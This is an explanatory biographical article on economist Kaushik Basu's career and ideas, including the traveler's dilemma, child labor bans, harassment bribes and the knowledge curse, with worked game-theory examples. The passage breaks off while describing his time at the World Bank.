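# Kaushik Basu: his career in economics and how he came to write about automation and AI

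## From St. Stephen's College to Cornell: training and academic career

Kaushik Basu (born 1952) is an Indian economist at Cornell University. He works on development economics, the study of why poor countries are poor and what might change that, and on game theory, the study of situations in which a person's best move depends on what others do. He was Chief Economic Adviser to India's government from 2009 to 2012 and chief economist of the World Bank from 2012 to 2016. More recently he has written and lectured on automation and artificial intelligence.

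Basu's degrees are all in economics, and he is not an expert on how AI systems work or how quickly they will improve. But much of the worry about AI is economic. If machines can do most jobs, who gets the income? And if each company or country does what is best for itself, can they all end up with a result none of them wanted? Basu had worked on both kinds of question for decades before they involved AI. He studied the first through research on landlords, moneylenders and farm workers, and the second through small abstract games.

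### Law, London and Amartya Sen

Basu (2024) recalls in *Reason to Be Happy* that, for as long as he could remember, he was going to go into law and take over his father's firm in Kolkata, P. C. Ghose & Co. He took a BA in economics at St. Stephen's College, Delhi, from 1969 to 1972, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), and went on to the London School of Economics (LSE) for a master's degree, which he finished in 1974. He already had his first economics degree when he changed his mind about a career in law, while in London.

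Basu gives most of the credit to Amartya Sen, who had moved from Delhi to the LSE in 1971 and would win the Nobel Prize in economics in 1998. In *Amartya Sen*, Basu (1999) describes lectures so full that students sat on the floor and the window sills. Sen lectured on investment planning and on social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' many preferences into one decision, and what any method of doing so can and cannot achieve.

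Basu's own illustration of the difficulty has three voters and three candidates, A, B and C:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Whoever takes office, a majority would have preferred another candidate. In pairwise votes, A beats B because voters 1 and 3 prefer A, B beats C because voters 1 and 2 prefer B, and C beats A because voters 2 and 3 prefer C.

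The Marquis de Condorcet had puzzled over such cycles in the eighteenth century. In the early 1950s Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes far beyond majority voting. He showed that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking can meet all four of these conditions: it works whatever preferences people have, it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks A against B using only how people rank those two, and it does not simply copy one voter. Basu calls this one of the most profound breakthroughs in economics, and he admires the proof for needing no hard mathematics, only a very long stretch of plain reasoning.

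In part of his work, Sen studied when majority rule avoids cycles. In the table, every candidate is somebody's favorite and somebody else's last choice. If all the voters agreed, for example, that A was not the worst, no cycle could arise, however much they disagreed about the rest. Real societies may well have enough such agreement for majority voting to work most of the time.

Basu writes in The India Forum's *A Window to the World from an Economist-Philosopher* (2022), a review of Sen's memoir, that Sen became his PhD adviser in 1974. The thesis topic grew out of Sen's inaugural lecture at the LSE, on what it means to call a person rational. Economists had largely accepted Paul Samuelson's answer that a person's preferences are whatever their choices reveal, so that being rational means choosing consistently. Sen doubted that this was enough. Basu applied the idea to governments, asking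 what a government's goals would have to be, given what it does, if it were pursuing them consistently. Sen recalled in LSE's *The Amartya Sen Lecture Law Economics and the Republic of Beliefs* (2015) that the goals came out as "absolutely bizarre". Basu finished the PhD in 1976, and Cambridge University Press published his book *Revealed Preference of Government* in 1980.

Sen's way of working also influenced Basu. In the 1970s the usual measure of poverty was the share of people below a poverty line. Sen pointed out that taking ten dollars from someone far below the line and giving it to someone just under it can lower that share, though the poorest person is now poorer. So he wrote down conditions (axioms) that a sensible measure ought to satisfy, and derived a measure from them. In 1985 Basu published a paper in *Econometrica* that broke one such axiom into parts. In much of his later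 work he likewise states his assumptions plainly, works out what follows, and, if the result is absurd, looks for the assumption that produced it.

He was not a disciple who could see no faults. In the 1999 essay, written to celebrate the Nobel Prize, Basu granted "some truth" to the charge that Sen's recent work was repetitive and populist, while insisting that it deserved a different standard from the early theorems. The two stayed close all the same. When the offer of the Indian government post came in 2009, Sen was one of the people Basu consulted, and told him to take it, as Bhattacharya, in *Lunch with BS*, reports from a 2011 interview. (In the same interview Basu corrected the common story that Manmohan Singh, the prime minister who made the offer, had taught him at the Delhi School of Economics.)

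### The prisoner's dilemma

Basu tutored at the LSE from 1975 to 1977 and lectured at Reading University in 1976–77. His paper *Information and strategy in iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Basu, 1977) studies the prisoner's dilemma when the same two players play it repeatedly.

The single game comes first. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's number first in each cell:

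| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gives the row player 3 and cooperating gives 2. If the other player defects, defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives 0. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated, which would have given them 2 each.

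Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Starting from 1, 1, a player who switches alone to cooperating drops to 0. Starting from 2, 2, a player who switches alone to defecting rises to 3, so mutual cooperation does not hold. The two concepts are easy to run together because here they point to the same place, but a Nash equilibrium asks for less. Plenty of games have Nash equilibria and no dominant strategies at all. (Which side of the road to drive on is one: left is best if everyone else drives on the left, and right if they drive on the right.)

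The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that a player who will meet the same opponent again can reward or punish what the opponent did last time. This doesn't lead to cooperation if both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds. Both defect in the tenth because no later round can be affected. Since they will defect in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it gives the same result for any known number of rounds.

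People in experiments do not behave like this and often cooperate a fair amount. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that rational players can cooperate if they are somewhat unsure about each other's options, motives or behavior. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages…*, a very small gap in the players' common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible.

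A simpler case, with no fixed last round, shows why the future matters. After every round there is a probability *p* of another one, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − *p*). Defecting now is worth 3 at once and 1 in each later round, or 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*). With these payoffs, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever *p* is one half or more.

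Information therefore matters a great deal, and Basu kept returning to the subject. He published on repeated games with an uncertain end in 1987 and on collusion between firms in finitely repeated games in 1992. His best-known game, the traveler's dilemma of 1994, came out of the same dissatisfaction with step-by-step reasoning.

### Village markets, seen from Delhi

Basu returned to India and joined the Delhi School of Economics, where he was a reader from 1978 to 1985 and a professor from 1985 to 1994. He spent some of those years away, at the CORE research center in Belgium, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and Princeton University. He recalls that you were more likely to find the School's best minds in the coffee house than in their offices.

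His main subject there was the village economy. In a poor village, the landowner may also be the only employer and the only person willing to lend money before the harvest, and he may settle rent, wages and interest in a single bargain. Economists call markets tied together in this way interlinked. Between 1982 and 1993, Basu published a series of papers on interlinked markets and the related topics of rural credit and tenancy.

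Basu's 1987 paper "Disneyland Monopoly, Interlinkage and Usurious Interest Rates" concerns a puzzle about rural lending. A landlord who also lends to his tenant can charge little interest and take his profit through the rent, much as an amusement park can keep the rides cheap and charge at the gate. By that reasoning, interlinked loans should carry modest interest, yet village moneylenders are notorious for charging high rates.

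An older puzzle is why sharecropping is so common. Under sharecropping, the tenant gives the landlord a share of the crop instead of a fixed rent, so a tenant who hands over half of every extra sack has only half the incentive to grow it. In 1992 Basu tied the practice to limited liability, meaning that a tenant who owns nothing cannot pay the rent when the crop fails.

A made-up example shows how limited liability can matter. The tenant can plant a safe crop worth 100, or a risky one worth 160 in a good year and nothing in a bad year, with good and bad years equally likely. The safe crop is worth more on average, 100 against 80. But with a fixed rent of 50, the tenant keeps 50 from the safe crop and an average of 55 from the risky one, because he keeps 110 in a good year and pays nothing in a bad one. If he cares only about the average, he plants the risky crop, and the landlord gets paid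 only in good years. If they split the crop equally, the tenant averages 50 from the safe crop and 40 from the risky one, so he plants the safe one. In this example the landlord does better by sharing, even if the tenant works a little less hard.

Basu criticized the theory of his field in *The Less Developed Economy: A Critique of Contemporary Theory* (1984), which he reworked in 1997 as *Analytical Development Economics*. He also wrote on surplus labor, and on wages where landlords have monopoly power. A common theme in much of this work seems to be how people fare in a bargain when they have few alternatives.

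In 1992 Basu founded the Centre for Development Economics at the Delhi School and became its first executive director. He held the post until 1996, two years after he had left for the United States. Basu writes that he was "beginning to drown in administrative work" when Cornell unexpectedly offered him a professorship, and that he and his wife, who had been settled in Delhi for seventeen years, accepted with some trepidation.

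### Cornell

Basu has been professor of economics at Cornell since 1994 and Carl Marks Professor of International Studies since 1996. Shortly before moving there, he reviewed a biography of the political theorist Harold Laski for an Indian newspaper and was frank about its faults. Within days of his arrival, Isaac Kramnick, who had co-written the book, called to say that he worked a few buildings away. They had lunch and became friends, and Kramnick introduced him to a circle that extended well beyond economics. Basu credits that group with much of his interest in politics and philosophy, though he says his own research stayed fairly mainstream.

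Basu ran Cornell's Program of Comparative Economic Development from 2000 to 2009 and chaired the economics department in 2008–09. His CV lists 32 completed PhDs that he supervised or co-supervised, and their titles give a fair idea of how the subject changed during his career. Garance Genicot wrote on credit, labor and coercion in 1999, and Valeria Bodishtianu wrote on misinformation, polarization and the influence of networks and AI in 2025.

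Basu first held an official position at the World Bank in the academic year 1998–99, as a visiting fellow in the chief economist's office. He became chief economist himself in 2012 and returned to Cornell when that job ended. From 2017 to 2021 he was president of the International Economic Association, a federation of national economists' associations. His honors include a fellowship of the Econometric Society (1991), the Padma Bhushan, one of India's highest civilian awards (2008), and a Humboldt Research Award (2021).

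Basu's home page still lists both Cornell titles. His November 2025 CV adds a nonresident senior fellowship at the Brookings Institution and a visiting chair at the University of Bath that runs to 2027. Since May 2025 he has co-chaired a United Nations expert group on measures of development that go beyond gross domestic product, the total value of what a country produces. Sen had argued for decades that income alone was a poor guide to how people live. The UN's Human Development Index grew out of that argument and combines income with education and life expectancy.

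## His main ideas and the books that carry them

Basu's best-known paper, a five-page article published in the *American Economic Review* in 1994, describes a game in which two players who reason carefully both end up with almost none of what they could have won. In much of his other work, he looked in less artificial settings for similar cases, in which each person chooses sensibly but the result is bad for all of them.

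### The traveler's dilemma

Basu tells the story in *The Traveler's Dilemma* (Scientific American, 2007). Lucy and Pete fly home from a remote island with identical antiques, and the airline damages both. The manager doesn't know what the antiques are worth and expects the travelers to inflate the price. So he asks each to write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, without conferring. If the numbers match, he pays both that amount. If they differ, he treats the lower number as the true price. Whoever wrote it gets $2 more than that price, and the other traveler gets $2 less. If Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, she gets $48 and he gets $44.

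If both write 100, they collect $100 each. But if Lucy expects Pete to write 100, she does better with 99, which pays her $101. Pete can work this out too, and if he writes 99, her best claim is 98. The same reasoning leads to 97, then 96, and so on down. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2, so two players who reason flawlessly get $2 each.

This is the backward induction of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, applied to a single choice. If the manager allowed only the numbers 2 and 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and 2 would be a dominant strategy. With the full range, 2 isn't dominant, because it is the best claim only against someone who claims 2 or 3. Against someone who claims 100, it pays just $4.

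Hardly anyone claims 2. At the University of Virginia, Monica Capra and colleagues had economics students play for real money, with claims between 80 and 200 cents. They varied the bonus and penalty from 5 to 80 cents. The equilibrium claim is always 80, but the students' average claim was 180 with the smallest bonus and 120 with the largest. When students played repeatedly, claims drifted down toward 80 if the bonus was large and up toward 200 if it was small.

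Failure to follow the reasoning can't fully explain why people choose high numbers, because game theorists choose them too. In 2002 Tilman Becker, Michael Carter and Jörg Naeve got 51 members of the Game Theory Society to play the original version against one another. Of the 45 who named a single number, three chose 2 and 33 chose 95 or more. Ten of those chose 100, which is odd, since 99 never does worse than 100 and sometimes does better. In Ariel Rubinstein's web survey of about 2,500 people, with no money at stake, 55 percent also chose the highest number allowed. Those who went a little below it took longest to decide, averaging 96 seconds against about 70 for the others who passed up the equilibrium, and may have been the ones thinking strategically.

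In *Experiments with the traveler's dilemma*, Basu, Becchetti and Stanca (2011) tested why a larger bonus for both players might lower claims. It could make a high claim riskier for a player, or it could lead the player to expect a lower claim from the other. They separated these explanations by varying each player's stakes, meaning the bonus and penalty, independently. A player's own stakes accounted for the entire effect of the larger bonus. The other player's stakes mattered only when a player's own were low, and when the two players' stakes differed, the claims people expected did not fit the claims people made. Risk aversion explained much of the change in choices. So people respond to incentives in this game, but apparently not by working through the other player's reasoning step by step.

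If you expect the other traveler to write a number in the 90s, it is rational to do the same. It is harder to explain why both travelers would expect this when each knows the other can reason down from 99. Basu thinks altruism and muddled thinking guide most real players, but he suspects that clever, ruthless ones would also choose large numbers. He would play about 95 himself. Replying to a reader in Scientific American, he blamed the paradox on the assumption of common knowledge of rationality, under which everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. He compared this assumption to the set of all sets, which mathematicians found natural until they traced several paradoxes to it.

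Basu more or less admits that he diagnoses the problem without offering a replacement theory. Others have tried to supply one. According to Science News' *Traveler's Dilemma*, David Wolpert and his colleagues suggested that people adopt different personae for different circumstances. Moro, Auday and Tohmé judged that no existing proposal satisfactorily explained why game theorists reject 2 even when playing each other, and offered another explanation.

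### Child labor

In Basu's traveler's dilemma, people mostly don't play the game's only equilibrium. His model of child labor can have two equilibria, and a country can get stuck in the worse one.

Basu and Van (1998), in *The Economics of Child Labor*, disagreed with the popular view that children work because employers are greedy and parents are selfish. They were willing to believe it of the employers. But even in very poor countries, they noted, the children of families that are not poor seldom work, which suggests that parents take their children out of work as soon as they can afford to. They built their model on two assumptions:

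- **The luxury axiom:** a family sends its children to work only if its income from other sources drops very low.
- **The substitution axiom:** adults can do the work that children do.

Suppose every family has one adult and one child and needs 10 a day to get by. A child does half as much work as an adult, for half the wage. If children join the workforce there is more labor to be had, so wages fall. Here are two invented countries:

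| | Adult wage if only adults work | Adult wage if children work too | Family income if children work too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Richer country | 12 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Poorer country | 8 | 6 | 9 |

In the richer country, an adult earns 12 if children stay out of work, and no family needs to send a child. If all the children work, an adult earns only 7, and every family has to send them. Both situations are self-sustaining. No family can escape the second one alone, because keeping one child at home doesn't raise wages. A total ban on child labor gets all the families out at once and raises each family's income from 10.5 to 12. The government could then repeal the ban, and the children would still stay out of work. Basu and Van call such a ban a benign intervention.

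The poorer country has only one equilibrium. Even with every child at home, an adult earns 8, which is not enough, so families send their children to work. A ban then cuts a family's income from 9 to 8. A ban makes such families poorer if the adult wage after it is lower than the combined wages of adult and child before it. If the adult wage with children working had been 5, a family would have earned 7.5, and the ban would have raised its income to 8.

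A country can move from one case to the other. Basu and Van suggested that Britain had only the bad equilibrium in the early nineteenth century, both by the middle of the century, and only the good one by 1900. If so, a ban would have mattered most in the middle period.

Whether there are two equilibria also depends on who gets the profits. In the basic model, employers can keep them all. If families in the richer country owned enough of the firms, they could live on an adult wage of 7 plus their share of the profits, and the bad equilibrium would disappear.

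Partial bans worried Basu and Van more than total ones. If a ban covers only a few firms, adults move into those firms, children move into the others, and nothing else changes. If it covers more firms, the children may all keep working, crowded into the remaining firms at lower pay. Basu and Van had in mind a bill then before the US Congress to block imports made with child labor. Garment makers in Bangladesh dismissed children in anticipation of it, and according to a press account the two economists quote, some of the children turned to breaking bricks or to prostitution.

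Some evidence seems to contradict the luxury axiom. Fan (2011), in *The Luxury Axiom, the Wealth Paradox, and Child Labor*, notes that several empirical studies found a "wealth paradox", in which children of better-off families sometimes work more. One likely reason is that families with land have somewhere for their children to work. Fan built a model in which both axioms hold and the paradox still appears, so the paradox may not disprove the luxury axiom.

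India provided a test of a partial ban. A 1986 law barred children under 14 from listed industries and occupations, but it was weakly enforced, largely exempted agriculture, and let families employ their own children in family businesses. In an extension of Basu's model, such a law lowers children's wages because employers who hire them risk fines or have to pay bribes. Families that depend on this income then need more work from their children.

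Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2020), in *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation*, compared children who had a sibling under 14 with children of the same age whose sibling was older, before and after the ban. A family with another child under 14 had more to lose if young children's wages fell. In their 2015 draft, having such a sibling raised a 10-to-13-year-old's chance of working by 0.9 percentage points, or about 7.8 percent of the rate before the ban. Child labor was falling throughout the period, so the law seems to have slowed the decline. Children's wages fell relative to adults', as the model predicts, and the effect was largest in poorer families and where inspections were more likely. The published version reports that younger children got less schooling, but finds no economically meaningful change in families' assets or calorie intake.

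Bans have worked elsewhere. In *The Short- and Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban*, Piza, Souza and colleagues (2024) found that a 1998 Brazilian law cut paid work among the urban boys it covered by 35 percent. Mexico raised its minimum working age from 14 to 15 in 2014 but set no penalties. In *Child Labor Bans, Employment, and School Attendance*, Kozhaya and Martínez Flores (2025) found that this change had no significant effect on child labor. A year later a second law added prison terms, large fines and limits on hiring anyone under 18. The chance that a 14-year-old worked then fell by 1.2 percentage points, or 16 percent, and school enrollment rose by 2.2 points.

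These results fit Basu and Van's warning that a ban's effects depend on how poor the families are and how much of the labor market it reaches. None of them shows a country moving from one equilibrium to the other. Good evidence of such a move would be children staying out of work after a government repealed a successful ban.

### Norms and law

Mexico put the same minimum working age into law twice, but only the second law reduced child labor. This raises the question of how effective laws work, which Basu studied for much of the 2010s.

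Basu came to it through social norms, on which he was already lecturing in 1999. In *Beyond the Invisible Hand* (2010) he disputes the usual reading of Adam Smith, that people who pursue their own interests in a free market serve the common good as if guided by an invisible hand. Economists have proved a version of this claim, that under certain conditions competition leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Basu objects that the people in these proofs can only buy, sell and work, while real people can also grab, cheat and walk away without paying.

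Basu gives the example of a taxi passenger who, at the end of the trip, already has what he wanted and will probably never see the driver again. Fear that the driver would make a scene or call the police does not explain why he pays, because a purely selfish driver could make the same scene after being paid and demand the fare twice. Usually neither of them considers cheating the other. Basu concludes that markets run on norms of honesty and trust that the theory takes for granted, so one cannot credit selfishness alone with the results.

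A skeptic can object that norms explain too much, since one can think up a norm that requires any behavior. *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) makes a stricter argument. Economists who study law usually follow Gary Becker, who assumed that a person tempted by crime weighs the gain against the likely punishment. On this view, a fine deters speeding by making it more expensive. Basu points out that the police officer and the judge who must impose the fine also have choices, and that the standard analysis treats them as robots that carry out whatever the law says.

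Once officials are players in the game, a new law is only ink on paper. Everyone can do what they could do before, and the same combination of actions has the same consequences. So if drivers slow down and officers fine those who don't, and nobody gains by doing otherwise, that pattern was already a possible equilibrium before the law. The law works by making people expect it. The driver expects the officer to fine her, the officer expects trouble from his superiors if he lets her go, and the superiors expect trouble from somebody else. If people don't expect this of one another, the law has no effect.

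Basu says a successful law creates a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to. The idea comes from Thomas Schelling, who asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, which has no advantage except that it comes to mind.

India's child labor ban shows how much leeway officials have in enforcing a law. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that inspectors had a reputation for taking bribes, and that a false age certificate cost 100 rupees in the 1990s. Between 2002 and 2008, the authorities made more than 3 million inspections and found about 163,000 violations. They prosecuted about 45,500 cases and won about 8,700 convictions. In 2015, after working in the Indian government, Basu gave a lecture in Chicago titled "Why are Laws So Poorly Implemented?"

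The theory has two difficulties. First, it fits a law that everyone obeys and a law that everyone ignores equally well, so it is better at explaining what happened than at predicting what will. Second, it is unclear why people believe in one law and ignore another. Mexico's second law came with penalties, press coverage and more inspections, all of which could have changed what employers expected, but Kozhaya and Martínez Flores acknowledge that their effects can't be separated.

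The other difficulty is with the claim that a law works only through what people expect of one another, because a law may also change what people want. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote to Basu in 1995 that if a country bans child labor for long enough, people may come to find it repugnant, much as many societies now find beating children repugnant. They would then keep their children out of work even after the ban was repealed, whatever their income and whatever their neighbors did. Basu and Van called this "eminently plausible" but set it aside because they wanted to see how far they could get by assuming fixed preferences.

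### The knowledge curse

Economists usually take it that learning more about one's situation can't hurt. For a rational person alone on an island this is true. Basu and Weibull (2024), in *A knowledge curse*, showed that it can fail for a group, even when nobody is hiding anything from anybody and the discovery gives people nothing new to do. (If it does give them something new, such as a better weapon, the danger is familiar.)

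In their example, two players each choose A or B. The payoffs depend on which of two equally likely phases the moon is in. The row player's payoff comes first.

**Phase 1**

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row plays A** | 4, 4 | 101, 1 |
| **Row plays B** | 1, 101 | 98, 98 |

**Phase 2**

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row plays A** | 102, 102 | 1, 103 |
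| **Row plays B** | 103, 1 | 2, 2 |

At first nobody knows that the moon matters, and the players see only the averages:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row plays A** | 53, 53 | 51, 52 |
| **Row plays B** | 52, 51 | 50, 50 |

Here A is the dominant choice. If the other player chooses A, A gives 53 and B gives 52. If the other player chooses B, A gives 51 and B gives 50. Both players therefore choose A and get 53, the average of 4 in phase 1 and 102 in phase 2.

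Then an astronomer discovers the phases, and everyone can see which one they are in. In phase 1, A is still dominant, so both players get 4. In phase 2, B is dominant, because it gives a player 103 rather than 102 if the other chooses A, and 2 rather than 1 if the other chooses B. Both switch to B and get 2, so their average payoff across the two phases falls from 53 to 3.

All of the loss comes from phase 2, where the payoff drops from 102 to 2. Because phase 2 occurs half the time, the average loss is 50 points. Each phase is a prisoner's dilemma. Choosing A gains a player 3 points in phase 1 and costs 1 point in phase 2, so players who can't tell the phases apart always choose A. This protects them from the dilemma in phase 2, but in phase 1 they are caught in it whether they know the phase or not.

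Could people simply decline to learn? Suppose only some of them know the phases, and they meet at random:

| | Against an uninformed player | Against an informed player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Uninformed player's average** | 53 | 2.5 |
| **Informed player's average** | 53.5 | 3 |

An informed player scores half a point more than an uninformed one against any opponent. If people copy whatever scores higher, or if higher scorers have more descendants, knowledge spreads until everyone has it and everyone gets 3 points. Nearly all of the harm from a person's learning falls on the people she meets.

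Basu and Weibull do not claim that this always happens. The paper is pure theory, and they picked numbers that make the fall dramatic. In another of their examples, two players may fight over a prize, and learning how much the loser would lose lowers the average payoff only from 1/3 to 5/16. The spread of knowledge also depends on their assumptions. In the moon game, if learning the phase took away more than half a point, nobody would learn it, and everyone would keep 53. If informed people mostly met each other, they would bear more of the damage themselves, and ignorance could survive. If the same two players met repeatedly, they might cooperate, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

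That last possibility matters because knowledge is useful here if people can agree on how to use it. Two informed players who both chose B in phase 1 and A in phase 2 would average 100, far more than they got without the information. Basu and Weibull give a more realistic example, an epidemic with several strains. People who don't know which strain is going around may all wear masks to protect themselves. Once they learn that it is a mild one, each may stop, even though everyone would be better off if all continued. A government could require masks or tax going without them. Basu and Weibull also put some hope in moral norms and in rules, such as constitutions, that people agree on before they know what is coming. They write that the curse would disappear if people cared enough about the common good.

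In *Reason to Be Happy* (2024), a book for general readers, Basu applies this way of thinking to everyday life. He argues that clear reasoning, with some game theory, can make people better at handling anger and envy as well as practical decisions. He also asks how far anyone is to blame for harm that a group does when no single member could have prevented it.

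## Policy work in Delhi, at the World Bank and since

Basu became India's Chief Economic Adviser in December 2009, on leave from Cornell. The adviser heads the economists in the Finance Ministry and leads the team that writes the Economic Survey, a yearly account of the economy that the finance minister presents to Parliament shortly before the budget. The post carries influence but little decision-making power. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had held it in the 1970s. Basu was a theorist with no experience of government. In *An Economist in the Real World* (2015), his book about the job, he writes that he at first observed the ministry much as an anthropologist would.

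### Prices, grain and the G20

Food prices were rising by nearly 20 percent a year when Basu arrived. In February 2011 he became chairman of a group Singh had set up to bring several ministries together on inflation.

In 2010 Basu favored ending government control of fuel prices, though he granted that this might raise inflation at first. Keeping fuel cheap cost the government money, and borrowing to cover that expense could push prices up later. The government stopped controlling the price of petrol that June. The Economic Survey of 2011 also linked inflation to a worthwhile policy, bringing poor people into the banking system, because banks can lend out savings that people used to keep at home as cash. The journalist P. Sainath mocked both ideas in a column for The Hindu, which The Morung Express reposted. He thought it perverse to suggest making fuel more expensive while food prices were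 rising fast.

Basu approached food policy by looking at what each person in the supply chain stood to gain. India's government buys grain from farmers at a guaranteed price and sells much of it cheaply to poor households through ration shops. A shopkeeper who gets wheat far below the market price can make more by selling it on the open market than to the poor. The 2010 Survey, Basu's first, proposed giving poor households coupons to spend at any shop. Shopkeepers would then pay the market price for grain and gain nothing by diverting it, and a household that was cheated could go to another shop. Parliament kept the ration shops in its 2013 food security law. Basu also wanted the government to sell its stocks in small lots to many buyers, since a few big traders could hold grain back to keep prices high.

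According to his CV, Basu led the Indian team in a G20 working group that India ran with Canada from 2009 to 2012. The group checked whether the economic plans of the world's largest economies were compatible. For example, countries can't all recover from a slump at once by exporting more than they import, even though that might be a sensible plan for each of them alone.

### Harassment bribes

In March 2011 Basu put a short paper on the ministry's website, with a note that the views were his own. In *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe*, Basu (2011) proposed that the law stop punishing people who pay what he called harassment bribes. These are bribes paid to get something one is already legally entitled to, such as a tax refund that an officer is holding back. India's anti-corruption law of 1988 punished giver and taker alike with six months to five years in prison and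 a fine. The law protected givers who testified against an official, but in 2008 a court limited this protection to people who had paid unwillingly and to trap the official.

Basu argued that when the law punishes the citizen and the official equally, both want to hide the bribe once it has been paid. He proposed doubling the official's fine, dropping the citizen's, and making a convicted official return the bribe. A citizen who had paid could then report the official without fear of punishment and get her money back. She might even write down the numbers on the banknotes beforehand. The official would foresee this and not ask for the bribe. This is backward induction, but with far fewer steps than in the traveler's dilemma. The proposal works only if both know about the immunity in advance, which is why Basu opposed pardoning people afterward.

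He pointed out several weaknesses himself. People who deal with the same officials repeatedly would often keep quiet to protect their reputation. Officials would risk blackmail and false accusations, and one who got caught might bribe whoever caught him. Basu also did not want full immunity for people who pay for something they have no right to, such as a contract they should not have won.

Jean Drèze, an economist on a council that advised the government, thought the central argument was wrong. In *The bribing game*, Dreze (2011) pointed out that a citizen can refuse to pay, pay and report the bribe, or pay and keep quiet. Immunity makes paying and keeping quiet more attractive too. Someone who wants a telephone line and expects a report to bring only legal costs and further harassment might refuse to pay while paying is a crime, but pay quietly once it is legal. He also asked how the law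 would tell harassment bribes from other bribes, and whether legalizing them would help build the honesty that Basu called for at the end of his paper. Sainath objected that poor people could neither gather secret evidence nor get far in court, and that officials would demand bigger bribes to make up for the added risk. By Basu's account, Singh said he disagreed with the proposal but told Basu to go on raising such ideas.

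Basu later studied the size of the bribe with Karna Basu and Tito Cordella. Their paper, *Asymmetric Punishment as an Instrument of Corruption Control* (2016), models a giver and a taker who bargain over the amount. Suppose a permit is worth 100 to a citizen, and the authorities catch one bribe in ten. If each side faces a fine of 100, each expects to lose 10. The citizen will then pay up to 90 and the official will accept anything over 10, so they might settle on 50. If the official faces the whole fine of 200, the citizen will pay up to 100 and the official will want at least 20, so they might settle on 60. The bribe is paid either way, but it is larger when only the official is punished, as Sainath feared. Moving the punishment onto the official prevents the bribe only if it also makes the citizen more likely to report it.

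Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013), in *Letting the Briber Go Free*, tested whether it would, with 360 students in Hyderabad. More than half of the students said that they had paid bribes in real life. Each played once, for real money, as an official or a citizen. The official could provide a service for free or demand up to 200 rupees for it. A paid bribe came to light 5 percent of the time if the citizen kept quiet and 40 percent of the time if she reported it. When it did, she got her money back, whether or not the rules also punished her. For a demand of 100 rupees, the citizen could expect these average earnings:

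| | Refuse | Pay quietly | Pay and report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Both punished** | 50 | 342.50 | 290 |
| **Only the official punished** | 50 | 355 | 390 |

Under Basu's rule, citizens chose to pay the bribe and report it in 59 percent of their decisions, up from 25 percent. The share of officials who demanded a bribe fell from 38 to 24 percent, though a drop that large could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.08). The experimenters had not doubled the official's fine, and citizens got the refund under both rules, so these changes came from immunity alone. Officials did not demand larger bribes to cover their risk. Citizens did not refuse less often either, but this is a weak test of Dreze's objection, because refusing was so costly in the game that few citizens did it under either rule.

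The experimenters also ran a version in which an official who escaped conviction could spend 50 rupees to take 150 from the citizen who had reported him, and 44 percent of the officials chose to do so. When officials could retaliate and convicted ones no longer had to return the bribe, citizens reported about as rarely as when both sides faced punishment. That version seems closest to the conditions Dreze and Sainath described. The theorists Dufwenberg and Spagnolo similarly concluded that the proposal's success would depend on good institutions and on reporting placing very little burden on citizens. Abbink and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on bribes for undeserved favors, in which punishing only one side led to more corrupt deals. So it matters a good deal whether a court can tell the two kinds of bribe apart.

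In 2018 Parliament made giving a bribe an offense in its own right, with up to seven years in prison, and ended the old protection for givers who testified. Spontaneous Order's *The Cracks in India's Anti-Bribery Law* describes this as the opposite of what Basu wanted. But the amendment also exempts anyone who was compelled to pay and reports it within seven days. This keeps part of Basu's incentive to report, and it partly meets Dreze's objection because people who pay and stay silent can still be punished. The deadline is a problem because after a week the citizen and the official again share an interest in silence, so an official can protect himself by withholding a citizen's passport until the eighth day. If, as Basu later argued, laws work through what people expect of one another, the exemption will do little unless citizens expect the police to act on their reports.

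### The World Bank

Basu left the ministry in July 2012 and became chief economist of the World Bank in October. The Bank lends to the governments of poorer countries. Its chief economist advises its president, runs its research department and oversees the World Development Report, a yearly study of a single topic.

In 2013 the Bank adopted the goals of reducing the share of the world's people in extreme poverty to 3 percent by 2030 and raising the incomes of the poorest 40 percent in every country, which it called shared prosperity. Basu had argued years earlier for judging countries by the income of their poorest fifth, for much the same reason: average income can rise when only the rich gain. But a country can make progress on the shared prosperity goal while inequality grows, for example if incomes rise 3 percent for the poorest 40 percent and 6 percent for everyone else.

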